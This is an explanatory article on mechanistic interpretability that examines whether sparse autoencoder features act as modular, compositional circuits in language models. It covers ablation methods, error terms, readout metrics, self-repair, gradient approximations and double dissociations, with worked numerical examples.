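# Do sparse autoencoder features form modular, compositional circuits in language models?

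## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would a modular circuit of features be?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to language models because the features are often easier to describe than the model's neurons. For example, one feature responds to apostrophes and another to words beginning with "w". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

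A good description of a feature is useful on its own, but researchers who rely on features often also assume that they are working parts of the model. They make this assumption when they explain a behaviour by a dozen features, or delete one feature to stop one behaviour. The assumption can be false even if every description is accurate.

### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A neuron is one unit inside the MLP, and its activation on a token is a single number.

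*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every attention layer and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so any component can affect any later one. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

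Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We learn little about what the model is processing from knowing that this neuron is active. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even worse units, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

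The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. If that is right, the units worth studying are directions, and the practical problem is to find them.

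### The autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector from the model, for example the residual stream at one token after one layer. The autoencoder first computes a list of feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector from its learned directions dᵢ, each of length one, plus a second bias c:

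x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c

The reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the error term:

e = x − x̂

Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the biases to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part penalises reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the total feature activation, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from few active features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, with a larger λ giving sparser activations but a larger reconstruction error.

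For example, suppose x = (3, 1), both biases are zero, and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the features have activations 2, 1 and 0, respectively, the reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8) and the error term is (0.4, 0.2). The loss is 0.2 for the squared error plus 3λ for the activations. The autoencoder has three directions in a two-dimensional space, and superposition likewise requires more directions than dimensions.

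Real autoencoders are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 features, and did most of their analysis on a run with 4,096. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a leaner version, mostly on residual streams, in which the encoder and the decoder share one matrix and the reconstruction has no bias. Later designs mainly change how sparsity comes about. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe the two that matter most here:

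- TopK keeps only the k largest feature activations on each example and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its activation passes a threshold that training learns for that feature.

A feature is one learned direction dᵢ together with its activation fᵢ on each token. Work on superposition also uses "feature" for the properties that the network itself represents. It is still unknown whether the autoencoder's directions match those properties, and Shi and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "latents" to avoid assuming that they do.

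The error term also matters because x equals x̂ + e exactly, so an explanation that mentions only features leaves out anything the model uses that the autoencoder has missed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the error terms of their autoencoders held 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

### Circuits and modularity

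A circuit is a sparse subgraph of a model's parts and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. The parts may be whole MLPs, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) or single neurons. Marks and colleagues build circuits from features and error terms at particular token positions, with connections showing which of these affect which others. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated (removed or replaced by a neutral value). In single-feature ablation, researchers remove one feature's contribution from an activation and run the rest of the model on what remains.

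Two further properties say what a circuit, or a single feature, does for a behaviour. The first is necessity. Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so a drop in performance proves little unless there is something to compare it with. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also remove a control set, which they draw at random from outside the circuit and match to it in size and in the kinds of component it contains. Their measure is:

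necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model answers 90% of a task's questions correctly, 80% with the control removed, and 40% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is (80 − 40)/90, or about 0.44.

A part can be necessary for one behaviour simply because everything depends on it, as a kettle needs the main fuse of the house. Specificity additionally requires that removing the part harm its own behaviour more than it harms others. Li and Subramani measure this by fixing the task and comparing circuits. They take the accuracy that a task loses when they remove its own circuit and subtract the average loss on the same task when they remove the circuits of other tasks. If the task in the example loses 50 points without its own circuit and an average of 48 points without another task's circuit, the gap is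 2 points, so its circuit is necessary but hardly specific.

A model is modular if it consists of parts that each affect a limited set of behaviours and can be changed without disturbing the rest. Modularity is a matter of degree, and it requires more than features with separate meanings. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on superposition, call activations decomposable if they break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. A model's activations can be fully decomposable without the model being modular, because two features with separate meanings can feed the same later neurons, so that changing one feature alters the other's effect. Li and Subramani note that methods for editing a model's knowledge, and some safety interventions, assume that circuits are modular, so identifying a circuit is not enough for those methods.

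### Three senses of "compositional"

Researchers hope that features will be both modular and compositional. The literature often treats three claims about composition as one, though each needs different evidence.

Features are compositional in the additive sense if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model is completing "At breakfast she poured herself a cup of". Removing a feature for hot drinks lowers the logit of "coffee" by 2, and removing a feature for mornings lowers it by 1. The features are additive if removing both lowers the logit by 3. If it falls by 5, each feature partly compensates when only the other is removed. If it falls by only 2, the morning feature has no effect once the drinks feature is removed.

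The reconstruction x̂ is a sum by construction, but the features' effects on the model's output may not add, because the computation after the autoencoder can make features reinforce or suppress one another. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) makes this point and proves that the effects are guaranteed to add if everything from the edited activation to the measured output amounts to a linear map plus a constant. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so how close a given behaviour comes to additivity has to be measured.

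In the serial sense, earlier features cause later features, which cause the output. In "The secretaries near the cars", a feature that detects a plural subject could activate a feature that promotes plural verbs, which would raise the logit of "have" over "has". Marks and colleagues found circuits like this in Pythia-70M. Cunningham and colleagues started with a feature that is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis, then searched earlier layers for the features that cause it to activate. A serial chain need not be additive. A later feature might require two earlier ones at once, in which case removing either has the same effect as removing both.

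Recombination is the most demanding sense of compositionality and the closest to what linguists mean by the term. The same parts combine in new ways to produce new behaviours, as when an English speaker who knows "untie" and "friend" understands "unfriend" on first reading it. For features, this would mean that a reversal feature and a friendship feature, each already used in other contexts, together produce sensible predictions for a word absent from the model's training data.

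Direct evidence for recombination is scarce. Marks and colleagues found that their circuit for verbs after a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like") overlaps a good deal with their circuit for verbs after a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars"). The two circuits reuse parts, but both constructions are common in English, so the overlap doesn't show what happens with a new combination. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes a more controlled experiment, which trains standard autoencoders on artificial activations built from 10, 50 or 100 known directions in a 50-dimensional space, with each direction active independently 20% of the time. Because the true directions are known, the experiment can test whether the autoencoder's activations remain predictable when several directions are active together. This is a precondition of recombination, but the experiment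 has no downstream language model, so it cannot show new behaviour.

### A readable feature need not do anything

Researchers usually know a feature by its label, a short description of the text that activates it. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write each label from samples of text on which the feature was active, then use the label to predict the feature's activation on other samples. The feature's interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. Among the first five features in one layer, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

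Some of these labels are clearly better than others, but even a perfect score would not show that a feature affects the model's output, because the procedure only compares one set of activations with another. A feature could activate on all legal language and nothing else even if no later layer used it. A feature with a poor label may also have a large effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, which their labelling procedure did not take into account.

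The training loss rewards the reconstruction of x, but it also leaves out what the model does with x afterwards. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one direction of high variance. An autoencoder that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so most of the 593 features described real structure in the activations that had little effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues reasonably see an advantage in this omission. Because training does not take a feature's downstream effects into account, those effects can serve as an independent check on the feature.

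Removing a feature sometimes has the effect its label predicts. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that activates on apostrophes, the logit that fell most was that of "s", the token one would expect after an apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. But an accurate label doesn't determine how large the effect is. According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text in models of different sizes. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, a fortyfold difference even though the label fits both neurons equally well. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features labeled with a single word, about the simplest label possible. Even for these features, the damage from removing one from the same language model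 depended on which family of autoencoders it came from.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a property. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed, and the sixth is that a feature-based account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Claims about modularity and composition must reach at least the fifth level, which even an accurate label cannot establish without an intervention.

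Sparse autoencoder features may be the parts a language model computes with, or only a readable description of its activations. Bricken and colleagues raised this issue when they introduced their autoencoder, writing that models might be "composed of features" in some fundamental sense, or that features might be "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not choose between the two views, but they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first.

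## How is a single feature ablated, and how can the measurement mislead?

Single-feature ablation tests what a feature does by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applies the method to vision models and prefers it to other edits because it has no strength to tune. Adding a feature requires choosing how much to add, whereas ablation removes exactly the amount present. Several of the experimenter's other choices can still change the result.

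### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text. Record the output and the activation vector x at the chosen layer.
2. Encode x with the autoencoder. This gives the feature activations, the reconstruction x̂ and the error term e.
3. Subtract the contribution of feature i, which is fᵢdᵢ, and leave the error term at its value from step 2.
4. Run the later layers on the result.
5. Compare the new output with the one from step 1.

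The later layers therefore receive:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ = (x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + e

Li makes the subtraction at every token, but it changes nothing where the feature is inactive, because fᵢ is zero there. When all the prompts follow one template, Marks and colleagues instead treat the feature at each token position as a separate part, so they can see where in a sentence it matters.

The two active features from the earlier example have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and activations 2 and 1. Suppose the error term is now (0.1, −0.1), so that x = (2.7, 0.7). Ablating feature 1 subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0.7, 0.7).

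A later neuron that reads the activation along d₁ receives 2.7 before the ablation and 0.7 after it. The reading doesn't fall to 0 because feature 2 points partly in the same direction and supplies 0.6, and the error term supplies the other 0.1. Projecting out the direction would instead remove everything along d₁, whatever its source. This would leave (0, 0.7) and bring the reading to 0, but it would also cut feature 2's contribution from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Ablation is therefore suited to testing what one feature contributes, and projection to testing whether the model needs anything at all along a direction.

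Ablating one feature can also disturb a computation that relies on another if their directions overlap. A neuron that reads along d₂ receives 2.18 before the ablation and 0.98 after it, even though feature 2's own contribution is unchanged.

### Why the error term has to stay

A simpler procedure is to encode x, set one feature to zero, decode, and pass the result to the later layers. In the example, they would receive (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.7, 0.7). This differs from the original x by (−2.1, 0.1), but removing the feature accounts for only (−2, 0) of the change. The remaining (−0.1, 0.1) comes from leaving out the error term.

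In practice, the reconstruction error can easily be larger than the effect under study, so a single feature's effect would have to be very large to stand out. Marks and colleagues found that replacing Pythia-70M's residual stream with the reconstruction, without removing any feature, raised the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. For the Gemma-2-2B autoencoders that Li and Subramani used, the error term accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22 on their task prompts.

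*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on single-cell gene data, describes the simpler procedure, with no step that adds the error back. Its specificity score is the average change in a feature's target outputs divided by the average change in the others. If the comparison is with the untouched model, both averages include the damage from the reconstruction. Damage spread evenly over the outputs would pull the score towards 1 and make a specific feature look unspecific. Comparing with a run on the unedited reconstruction would avoid this, but the results would then apply to a model that is already impaired.

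The error term must also stay at its clean value. Recomputing it as x minus the edited reconstruction would cancel the whole edit. In the example, the error would become (2.1, −0.1), and adding it to the edited reconstruction (0.6, 0.8) would give the original (2.7, 0.7). Li and Subramani compute the error once, on the clean input, and hold it fixed.

Keeping the error term can leave part of a property intact after the ablation, because the error term may contain whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. A small effect might then mean that the model hardly uses the property, or that the feature covers only part of it.

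### What to measure

The change in output needs a readout, a number that summarises it. Four are common for language models:

- The target logit is the score of one chosen token. It picks up small effects, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit matters only relative to the others. Researchers often use the difference between two candidate answers instead.
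- The log-probability of the correct token takes all its competitors into account.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer comes first, so it changes only when another answer overtakes it.
- KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. It picks up effects on tokens that nobody thought to check, but it doesn't show whether the change helped or harmed.

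The choice of metric can decide whether a feature seems to matter. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model always scored the correct name higher than the other, by an average of 3.73 logits. Munigety found features that respond to particular names, and removing one reduced that margin by about 0.7 logits. Yet with fifteen of them removed at once, the model still gave the right answer on 98% of prompts, so the features would appear to do almost nothing if accuracy were the only measure.

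Accuracy can also fail to show a feature's effect when the model does little better than guessing. In Li and Subramani's experiments, Gemma-2-2B got 51% of true-or-false logic questions right, so removing even a feature it relied on could hardly have lowered its score.

A readout also depends on where in the text it is taken. Cho and colleagues measure the logit of a feature's own word, averaged over the tokens on which the feature is active. If the feature activates when the model reads that word, this logit is the score for the same word coming next, which is rarely likely. A change in the logit shows that the feature can influence the output, but it is weak evidence that the model needed the feature to make a good prediction. The readout also misses effects on later tokens. In "The secretaries near the cars", a feature for plural subjects may be active at "secretaries", but the model chooses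 between "has" and "have" after "cars".

### What to put in the feature's place

Setting a feature's activation to zero is only one way to remove it. Li and Subramani distinguish several alternatives, which replace the activation with some other value:

- Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on a different input, usually one that differs from the original only in the property under study.
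- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant keeps the model's loss lowest.

Zero is an arbitrary value for ablating a neuron. A neuron whose activation is usually near 3 might never reach 0 in normal use, so setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input that did not occur in training. The resulting damage may reflect the strange input more than the neuron's function.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, argue that sparse autoencoder features are different because a feature becomes active only when some part of the activation vector departs from its average, which the bias c supplies. Zero is therefore a feature's default value. Marks and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Their residual stream autoencoders have 32,768 features, of which between 54 and 108 are active on a typical token, so the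 average feature is at zero on more than 99% of tokens.

The argument is good for features that are rarely active, but some features may be active on most tokens, and for these zero is as unusual as it is for a neuron. The argument also relies on the bias. Without one, as in Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders, the features have to supply the average activation, and zeroing a feature may remove part of it.

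A value can also be normal for a feature in general but abnormal in context. For example, a feature for plural subjects is normally active after "The secretaries". Setting it to zero may leave the later layers with a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which ordinary text would seldom produce. Resampling all the relevant features from "The secretary" avoids this by supplying a singular subject. Resampling only the plural feature doesn't help if that feature is inactive after "The secretary", because its replacement value is also zero.

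Mean ablation can mislead in a different way, by leaving some or all of a feature's contribution in place. Over ordinary text, a rarely active feature has a mean close to zero, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. Over the prompts of a single task, the two can differ a great deal. Suppose that feature 1 in the worked example has activation 2 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and that half the prompts have plural subjects. Its mean is then 1. On a plural prompt, mean ablation leaves (1.7, 0.7), which removes only half of the feature's contribution. On a singular prompt, it adds a contribution where there was none. Mean ablation also preserves whatever the prompts have in common, so if a feature has activation 2 on every prompt, ablating it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

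Zero ablation removes everything the feature contributes, while mean ablation removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Optimal ablation replaces the feature's activation with the constant that does the least harm, so any remaining damage must come from losing information that varied with the input. Marks and colleagues set features to zero when they estimate a feature's effect on single inputs, and to their mean at each token position when they test whether a circuit reproduces the model, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

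Li and Subramani checked whether choosing zero or mean ablation affects their results. They ablated circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and circuits of individual neurons in five models and compared the accuracy drops. At their main setting, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Average necessity also changed little. The largest differences were in one set of neuron circuits from two Llama models, where necessity fell from 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation to 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation.

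This is reassuring for comparisons between circuits, but the check didn't include sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani set to zero throughout. So the case for using zero as the baseline for features still depends mainly on Hanna and Mueller's argument.

### What to compare the result with

Randomly chosen features are too weak a control for a feature ablation, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Almost any active feature would look important by comparison. In their experiments with features, Li and Subramani therefore draw controls only from features that receive a score on at least one of the task's training examples. A feature can receive a score only if its activation differs between an original prompt and its altered version.

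The size of the edit also matters. Each direction has length one, so subtracting fᵢdᵢ moves the activation by a distance of fᵢ. Removing a feature with activation 10 therefore moves it five times as far as removing one with activation 2, and might do more damage for that reason alone. Cho and colleagues control for this by pairing each feature with a random one from the same autoencoder whose average activation, when active, is within a factor of two. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a looser control for sets of features. It compares each set with a random set of the same number of features, which doesn't ensure that the two edits are equally large.

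Comparisons can also be unfair when some features are active more often than others. If the readout is an average over all tokens, a feature active on 10% of them has a hundred times as many chances to affect it as a feature active on 0.1%. Researchers can match controls for frequency, or average only over tokens where the feature is active, as Cho and colleagues do. Averaging only over those tokens measures the effect per activation rather than the feature's total importance to the model, which an average over all tokens measures.

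Controls also have to account for how researchers chose the features. Cho and colleagues selected features whose directions resemble the embedding of a particular word, the vector that represents it at the model's input. If such a direction also points towards the word at the output, subtracting it would lower the word's logit almost automatically. They therefore repeated the comparison with controls whose directions resemble embeddings about as closely. Ablating the chosen features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine combinations of model, autoencoder and layer, so the selection method doesn't explain the whole effect.

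### Direct effects, indirect effects and self-repair

A feature in the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. Its contribution stays in the stream until the final matrix turns the stream into logits, which is its direct effect. Attention layers and MLPs also read the contribution on the way and change their own outputs in response, and these changes make up its indirect effect. An ordinary ablation measures the two together. (Marks and colleagues call the whole change an "indirect effect". The term comes from causal analysis, where it refers to the effect of an input that passes through a chosen part, by whatever route the part then acts.)

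The direct effect is easy to calculate if we ignore the normalisation before the final matrix. Suppose the matrix computes the logit of "coffee" by multiplying the two coordinates of the stream by 0.5 and 0.2 and adding the results. Subtracting (2, 0) from the stream then lowers the logit by 1. If the logit falls by only 0.3 when we run the later layers, those layers have added back 0.7.

The balance between the two routes depends on depth. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that ablations in late layers changed the target logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in early layers, depending on the family of autoencoders. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the ratio was only about 3 or 4. But across the two models, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance in later layers as late ones did. Some of this difference is expected, because early features have more layers after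 them. Still, measuring only the output would make many early features look unimportant even when removing them had changed a good deal of the computation.

Later layers sometimes make up for a removed part, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect.

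Part of the repair that Rushing and Nanda found comes from rescaling. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. In the worked example, the vector's length falls from 2.79 to 0.99, which makes the remaining contributions almost three times as large after the division. The change would be far smaller in a real stream, where one feature is a small part of the total. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that respond to the removal by restoring what was removed.

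Both studies removed attention layers or heads, so they don't show how much self-repair follows the removal of a single feature. If self-repair occurs, an ablation will underestimate what the feature does in the intact model. Researchers can check by holding later components at the values they had before the ablation. If the ablation then has a much larger effect, those components were compensating.

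Redundancy can also make the effect small. If another feature or the error term already carries the same information, no later layer has to change its behaviour. Munigety's result could reflect either redundancy or self-repair. The fifteen name features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, against 99.7% for the full autoencoder, so the model might have recovered the name from the large remainder. The "recovery" rate that Cho and colleagues report measures how much information about the token remained in the edited layer, like the 0.7 left along d₁ in the worked example. They read the target token's rank directly from that layer and count the feature as recovered if the rank stays within twice its original value. The rate doesn't measure self-repair, because the rank is read before any later layer has run.

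### Estimating ablations from gradients

An exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for each feature. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani had between about 10,700 and 31,100 features to score on each example and 1,000 examples for each task, which would mean more than ten million runs per task. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest method is attribution patching. If m is the readout, the estimated effect of setting feature i to zero is:

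estimated effect = −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

The gradient ∂m/∂fᵢ is the rate at which the readout changes for small changes in the feature's activation. One backward pass gives this rate for every feature. The estimate treats the rate as constant as the activation falls to zero.

Attribution patching fails when the readout's rate of change varies between the feature's actual activation and zero. Suppose the readout rises at a rate of 1 with feature 1 until the feature's activation reaches 1, then levels off. At the actual activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but setting the feature to zero would lower the readout by 1. Attribution patching can also overestimate the effect. If the readout stays at 0 until the activation reaches 1.5 and then rises at a rate of 1, the predicted fall is 2 and the real one is 0.5.

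Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the original value and the replacement. In the first case, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is the correct −1. Marks and colleagues use ten points. They compared both estimates with exact ablations on 30 inputs and found that attribution patching was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were considerably better. Hanna and Mueller also use integrated gradients because they consider plain attribution patching often inaccurate.

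More careful approximations can still give different results. Li and Subramani scored attention heads and MLPs with a form of integrated gradients and with relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass to approximate real interventions more closely. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared about 23% of their combined components, less than the 56% overlap between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. These figures are for whole components rather than features, but they are a good reason to use gradient scores only to shortlist features, and then ablate those features exactly.

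## What would a clean ablation result show about modularity?

In a clean ablation result, removing a single feature sharply reduces one behaviour and leaves the others unchanged. Munigety's name features come close, because removing one had a modest effect on prompts where its own name was the right answer and almost none on other prompts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports only a claim about how one edit changes one measure on the prompts tested. A clean result is therefore not enough to show that a feature is a module, because modularity also concerns how the feature combines with other parts and what it does elsewhere, and a single ablation measures neither.

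### Different computations can give the same result

Suppose that two features, A and B, are both active and affect the logit of the correct answer through one later part of the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which such a part can combine its inputs. It can add them, it can respond only when both are present (AND), or it can respond fully when either is present (OR). If each active feature counts as 1, the losses are:

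| Rule | Logit with both features | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing feature A lowers the output by 1 under both the additive rule and the AND rule, so that ablation can't distinguish the two rules. But under the AND rule, editing feature B changes A's effect, so a clean ablation result doesn't show that a feature works independently.

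This kind of dependence could explain why some effects don't carry over to new prompts. Munigety changed the sentence frame to one like "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to". The name features were only 10–20% weaker than usual, but the average loss from removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. The new wording may have changed other features that these effects depend on, although the experiment didn't identify any.

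Under the OR rule, removing either feature alone leaves the logit unchanged, even though the logit depends entirely on the pair. A null result therefore doesn't show that a feature has no role. Chen and colleagues found that OR combinations in language models typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND combinations often join different functions that are all necessary. Self-repair can also produce the OR pattern.

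Researchers can also start from a run in which everything is corrupted and restore one part at a time. Restoring A alone recovers 1 under the additive and OR rules and nothing under the AND rule. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that removing parts from an intact run finds all the AND and additive inputs but can miss OR inputs, while restoring parts to a corrupted run finds all the OR and additive inputs but can miss AND inputs. Most methods for finding circuits only remove parts, so they tend to miss backups.

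Some tests exclude interactions by design. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses small models whose true features are known and inputs on which only one feature is active. Its specificity score, like the one for the single-cell gene models, is a ratio that compares the change in the target with changes elsewhere. A high score is good evidence of a clean effect, but because only one feature is active, the test can't show whether that effect depends on a second feature.

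### What a double dissociation adds

Suppose that removing a feature for plural subjects ruins a model's subject–verb agreement but not its ability to close parentheses. Agreement may simply be the more fragile behaviour. A second feature helps to exclude this explanation, as in the following invented table of accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Feature removed | Subject–verb agreement | Closing parentheses |
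|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 40 | 2 |
| Open parenthesis | 1 | 35 |

Removing the plural feature causes a loss of 40 on agreement, which on its own shows only that the feature matters for agreement. The loss of just 2 on parentheses shows that the damage was not general. Removing the other feature harms parentheses but spares agreement (bottom row), so the small loss on parentheses in the first case can't be explained by their simply being hard to disrupt.

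Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who considered patients with temporal lobe damage who could no longer tell shapes apart by sight but could still do so by touch. Sight may simply be more vulnerable to that damage, so Teuber also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who could tell shapes apart by sight but not by touch.

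We have to compare the numbers down the columns as well as along the rows. Suppose that removing one feature lowers the agreement score by 5 points and the parentheses score by 20, while removing another lowers them by 60 and 40. The first removal hurts parentheses more and the second hurts agreement more, but both features could still feed a single system, which the second removal damages more. The agreement score might barely fall under mild damage and drop sharply under severe damage, while the parentheses score falls steadily. Davies credits this point to Tim Shallice, who requires that each removal harm its own behaviour more than the other removal does. The invented table meets this requirement, since 40 is more than 1 and 35 is more than 2.

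Even a proper double dissociation doesn't prove that two systems are separate. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another with the opposite problem. It would be wrong to infer separate digestive systems for the two foods, because they share nearly all of the machinery and the difference probably arises late in digestion.

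Simple circuits can behave in the same way. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, damaged a memory circuit of seven logic gates that could either repeat its input or hold one value. The circuit had no separate subsystem for either task, yet five kinds of damage stopped only the repeating, nine stopped only the holding, and sixteen stopped both.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, removed single units from trained neural networks and compared the damage with an analysis of what each unit encoded. One network classified logical arguments using nine hidden units. It made these numbers of errors on each kind of argument after losing each unit:

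| Unit removed | "Or" | "Not both" | "If … then" (modus ponens) | "If … then" (modus tollens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 66 | 59 | 9 | 58 |
| 4 | 67 | 0 | 48 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

Units 5 and 6 show a clear double dissociation between "if … then" and "not both". Yet the analysis showed that unit 5 was tuned to both kinds of argument, even though the network made no errors on "not both" after unit 5 was removed. Removing any of the first four units harms performance on at least three of the four kinds of argument. A report on units 5 and 6 alone would therefore make the network look much more modular than it is.

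### What a clean result leaves open

Ablation results support some claims while leaving stronger ones open:

| Result | Supported | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature harms a behaviour more than a matched control does | The behaviour depends on the feature on these prompts | It depends on the feature as much on other prompts |
| Removing a feature changes nothing | The behaviour survives without the feature | The feature has no role |
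| Only one of the tested behaviours suffers | The feature is specific among those behaviours | The feature works independently of other features |
| Two features give a double dissociation | The behaviours differ in more than fragility | Separate systems produce them |

Picking out clean cases is a much worse problem for sparse autoencoders than for a network with nine hidden units. Li and Subramani used a set of 425,984 features for Gemma-2-2B. If one in ten thousand looked clean by chance, researchers would have about 43 to report. They can guard against this by choosing features before measuring their effects, or by retesting the clean ones on new prompts and reporting what share of all tested features they make up.

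Ablating a feature in the last layer can also give a clean result for a trivial reason. If the feature's direction raises the logit of "coffee" and little else, removing it lowers that logit, and there are no later layers for the damage to spread to. The effect is specific, but we learn nothing from it about how the model chooses words.

Sparsity also makes it easy for an ablation to have a specific effect, even without modularity. Removing a feature that is active only on French text can't harm the model's English, however tangled the later computation is. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) notes a similar problem in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks. When damage to one subnetwork has a local effect, it is unclear whether the functions are separate or the routing makes them look separate. A lack of damage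 is therefore most informative for behaviours during which the ablated feature is normally active.

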